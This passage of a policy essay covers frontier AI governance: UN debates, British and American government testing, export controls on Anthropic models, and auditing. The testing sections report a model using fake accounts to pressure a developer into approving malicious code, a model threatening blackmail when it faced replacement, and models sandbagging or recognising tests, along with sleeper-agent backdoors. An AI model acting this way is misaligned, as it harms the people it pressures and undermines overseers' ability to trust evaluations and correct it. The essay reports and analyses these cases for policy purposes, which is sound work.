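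Britain sided with those who wanted common rules. Its foreign secretary, Miliband, told the Council that governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and that countries would enjoy the full benefits only once regulation was in place, as 尚 and 谭 report. The evening before, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told the General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted G20 members to work towards common global principles and standards that would give governments the transparency and access they need, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). In the same speech, Burnham announced a defence partnership on AI with the United States, although President Trump rejects such global rules, as Stan notes in *'Rise to this moment'* (2026).

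The United States refused to let any international body govern AI, but it did not reject all cooperation. It belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain chairs, according to a Foreign Office answer to Parliament on 28 September. The NYU Center on International Cooperation also describes a limited US–China deal on AI incidents. Washington was therefore willing to compare measurements with allies and even to deal with its main rival on accidents. Clark's original request, for measurement, could still be met despite the American objection, but Bengio's request for licensing would depend on national governments.

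### The call for control

Two days before the Council met in 2026, a group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which is much closer to Clark's subject than anything Council members said in 2023. They call on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

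The first signatories of the statement, which the Dutch government released on 22 September, came from twenty countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain, France, Japan and India were missing at its release. By 25 September the total had reached 26 countries, still without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

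The call's signatories want tests before release and access for the people who run them, both of which were missing from Clark's speech. They are vaguer about who would make the tests mandatory. They address the demand to companies, which could drop any test they had required of themselves. The signatories also don't say whether the qualified evaluators should work for governments or private firms.

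Britain, France and Japan did sign a later text, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November, and the United States and China again did not. The signatories cite the September Council meeting and commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. This would at least let governments that cannot run their own tests compare the results of other people's. The wording on access is softer than in September. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. The softer wording may have been necessary to get the companies to sign, but it removes much of what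 made the September call useful.

### From all governments to a coalition

Clark addressed "the Governments of the world", but Anthropic's later proposals give priority to a smaller group. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei favours a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. He treats universal participation as a more distant hope. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) welcomes Amodei's support for binding domestic rules but thinks the international half of his plan would fail.

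Ryan's reason is that the dangers Amodei describes, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help, would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. He argues that verification requires access to rival states, where some of the risks are, and that countries are less likely to obey rules they didn't help write. He notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections were designed for rivals as well as friends. He also objects that the essay mentions developing countries, many of which have weak health systems and cyber defences, only as possible recipients of benefits. He would start a General Assembly process on verification and authorise a body with broader legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

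Ryan is right about verification, but the nuclear precedent supports his case less than he suggests. Guterres told the Council in 2023 that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "while leaving very little trace", so inspectors would have much less to count. Ryan recalls that talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. He sensibly concludes that the design work should begin early. But Kratsios's speech suggests that the United States would also reject a UN certifying body. A coalition of democracies would face the same problem, because without the United States it would include few of the companies that build frontier models.

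In September, three months after Ryan's article, Amodei asked the Council for global testing standards and for agreements that all countries could support. These requests were broader than his essay. Anthropic can consistently want to reserve chips for allies and to agree on bioweapon tests with every country. But a country cut off from advanced chips has little reason to open its laboratories to inspectors from the countries that cut it off. Zhang had already complained of such technological barriers in 2023, at the meeting where Clark asked the world's governments to come together.

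## What governments can now test, and on whose terms

Britain and the United States began testing frontier models without waiting for the Security Council to reach an agreement. To do this, a government needs staff, money, a technical method, access to the models, and authority to act on what it finds. Britain has built a well-regarded team of testers but cannot make a company hand over a model. The United States has shown that it can force a model off the market, but it has published very little about the tests behind its decisions.

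### Staff and money

Rishi Sunak set up Britain's AI testing body in November 2023 out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, and a later government renamed it the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. The American body began as the AI Safety Institute inside NIST and became CAISI, also in 2025.

The British institute is now a directorate of the science and technology ministry (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). Stan reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) that Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. That ranking compares it only with other governments' testers, of which there are few. Comparing its funding with that of the companies whose models it tests would tell us more about whether the money is enough.

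Almost two years after his speech, Clark was still pressing for investment in testing, asking a US House committee to fund it at CAISI (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark, 2025). He wanted the tests to cover both national security risks and stranger ones, such as a model that resorts to blackmail. By then, CAISI's job was to manage voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations.

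In June 2026, an order by President Trump gave some of the most sensitive work to other agencies. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The three agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Choosing the National Security Agency makes sense for cyberattacks, because it knows far more about hacking than a civilian measurement office does. But if hacking ability alone decides which models the government reviews, a model that is unremarkable at hacking could escape review even if it is dangerous in biology, which was Clark's example of misuse in 2023.

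### Technical method

Clark's 2025 testimony describes in some detail what a frontier evaluation involves. Anthropic had tested two versions of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The tests included hacking exercises in a controlled environment, tasks in speeding up the training of another AI model, and questions about pathogens and biological weapons. On the training task, the newer R1 achieved a median speed-up of 8.5%, compared with 0.4% for the original, 200% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced human engineer. Of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, the newer R1 refused to answer 4, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13.

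These figures are more informative than a general warning about Chinese AI, but they come from a company assessing a competitor while asking Congress to restrict chip exports to China. The samples are also small. With 24 questions, one changed answer moves the refusal rate by about four percentage points. Clark deserves credit for reporting a result unfavorable to his company, which was that R1 beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one biological weapons test.

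Clark also argued that such evaluations should stay secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. The argument is sound, but when a test is secret, everyone else has to trust whoever runs it. That is a good reason for governments to design and run their own tests, as Clark recommended.

Britain's institute has done so, and one of its 2026 evaluations shows both the value of such tests and their limits. In it, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A year earlier, Clark had described a test in which Claude Opus 4, working as an assistant at a fictional company, learned that an executive planned to replace it and sometimes threatened to reveal his affair. He told the House that nobody had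 yet seen this behaviour in the real world, whereas the British test involved a developer who had not volunteered.

The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is that Anthropic's training improved, and the other is that the newer models recognised the evaluation. The difference matters because better training should carry over to ordinary use, while good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may disappear once the test is over. A score alone cannot show which explanation is right. The testers would have to vary the clues that give a test away, read the model's reasoning, or watch how it behaves after release.

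Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing company Apollo Research have all shown that frontier models can tell tests from real use with high reliability. Some models reason about how to respond, and may deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities (sandbagging) or act more cooperatively than they otherwise would. O'Brien wants policymakers to keep models' reasoning readable, standardise access for outside evaluators, and strengthen safeguards after release.

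Tests can miss a danger even when a model is not adapting to them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes evaluation results as lower bounds on what a model can do. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, testers can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set, but a determined attacker with more time and better tools might get further. So although a successful attack in the laboratory proves that a capability exists, testers can't rule the capability out when an attack fails.

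Testers can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 conversations. A tester who runs 1,000 conversations has roughly a one in ten chance of seeing it. If a million people then each have one conversation with the released model, it will happen about a hundred times.

Clark acknowledged some of this in 2025. He cited Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appears, as evidence that some risks are difficult to test for. He concluded that this "underscores a need for trust in AI model developers". He was now asking for trust where evaluations fall short, whereas in 2023 he had told the Council that good evaluations would let companies earn it. But if a model's outputs may not reveal a danger, that is at least as good a reason to let evaluators see more than outputs,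 including how the developer trained the model and what its staff found.

### Access to unreleased models

Anthropic signed a voluntary memorandum of understanding with NIST in August 2024. Clark told the House that the company gained the government's expertise in assessing threats, and policymakers got an early view of new models. Anthropic kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release AI systems", and he pointed out that it had released some of the world's most capable models while taking part in government tests. He meant this as reassurance that testing need not slow a company down. That autonomy also meant the government had no right to stop a release, however alarming its findings.

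Britain's access was voluntary too. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to the UK institute. The Financial Times broke the story, and Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Jones reports that in the same week the institute tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rates as having a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The institute therefore had the staff and methods for this kind of testing but lacked access to Mythos 5.1.

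Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. It did not explain why a government safety tester had to wait along with ordinary customers. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

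A likelier reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Anthropic declined to comment, but Politico wrote that the company appeared to have agreed.

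If the request reached Anthropic before 1 September, "declined" is a misleading word for what the company did. Anthropic could in principle have refused, since it was not an order. But the government making the request had forced the company to withdraw two models in June, and few companies would have wanted to find out whether they could refuse without consequences.

The White House soon relented. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access and credited close work with the United States. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" about testing the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

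In 2023 Clark described an information advantage that companies hold over governments. The Mythos 5.1 episode gave one government an advantage over a close ally. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that British officials worried that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier AI. Countries with no testing institute have even less to bargain with. Private evaluators also depend on companies' goodwill. Apollo Research (2026), one such evaluator, says several companies have voluntarily given outside testers early access.

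### Authority to act

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which called for a voluntary framework through which the government could get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. He specified that the order does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that compulsory licensing would need either an existing statute, which Trump did not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

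Ten days later, the administration used existing export control powers when the Commerce Department ordered that foreigners be cut off from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched both off for all customers late that evening, as Kahn reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). On 26 June the department let some "trusted partners" have Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Both models returned on 1 July.

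The government did not base this intervention on any published test. It did not publish the directive either, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes. Most of what the public knows about the government's grounds comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making them sound weak. The company said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

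Officials may well have had good evidence, and a government should not publish in full a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. But they could have published the severity of the problem, the type of test and the condition for lifting the order without helping an attacker. The classified benchmarking process could not have supplied a settled standard, because under the order the agencies had 60 days to develop the process, and the Commerce Department acted after ten days.

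OpenAI's next release went differently, probably not by coincidence. On 26 June the company previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it had limited the launch at the government's request. Sam Altman wrote "Bad news" when he announced the restriction. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer, so the framework is voluntary in name only.

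Adam Conner, who wrote that article, made the case again in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare. He pointed out that the administration had still not released its framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Think tanks on both sides of politics share his conclusion. The Center for American Progress is close to the Democrats, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already called the programme involuntary preapproval in June.

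*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who say the administration now decides which companies and other bodies get the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. The White House rejects this description, and an official said it does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

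Conner is right that companies now behave as if they need permission, but "licensing" may be too generous a word, because a normal licensing system tells applicants what standard to meet and gives them some way to challenge a refusal. An AI developer facing an unpublished framework has neither, so it has to guess what officials want. Conner worries about favouritism, and imagines an administration that gives one political party's national committee early access to a new model and denies it to the other. He also accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to provide that power along with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, has sued for information about the framework, as Allen explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

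The Trump administration has since gone further in at least one way that does not depend on testing. Its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Britain has no comparable power over American developers. A private member's bill due before Parliament in September would require the government to restrict possible precursors of superintelligent AI, but such bills rarely become law, and this one would apply to development in Britain. The British government can still use AI to strengthen its own defences. Narayan said two pilot projects had used frontier models to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. He also set up a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks.

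### What "independent" requires

Private evaluators could do some of the testing that governments cannot, if they are independent enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would withstand deception. By this standard, even the best current assessments lack features routine in older industries.

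Amodei has promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which would partly meet that standard. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The doubt is reasonable while the company chooses its evaluators, because Bak-Coleman's worry about evaluators who hope to be invited back still applies. Independence would require someone other than the developer to select the evaluator and secure its funding. The evaluator would also decide what it needs to see and publish its conclusions without needing the developer's permission.

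Under the voluntary accord that Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know what standards their controls must meet.

Companies also hire their own financial auditors, and their accounts are still useful. But the law determines who may audit them, what auditors can demand to see, and what happens to auditors who approve false accounts. The accord will need similar rules if its auditors are to be more than consultants, and Anthropic's proposal for mandatory third-party tests would too.

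### Whether standards now exist

Clark told the Council in 2023 that there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems. The claim about best practices would be wrong today. Government testers in two countries have examined models before release, developers have worked out methods for measuring dangerous capabilities, and researchers have described what a serious audit would involve.

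The first part still largely holds. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, wrote that a lack of technical standards can lead assessors to design their studies inconsistently. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't make clear what that means in practice. In November 2026, the governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration were still promising to develop a common framework for evaluation.

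A common framework would let a government compare one laboratory's results with another's. It would not by itself have settled the disagreement between Anthropic and the British institute over why the newer models behaved better, because testers would also need a dependable way to tell a safer model from one that has recognised the test.
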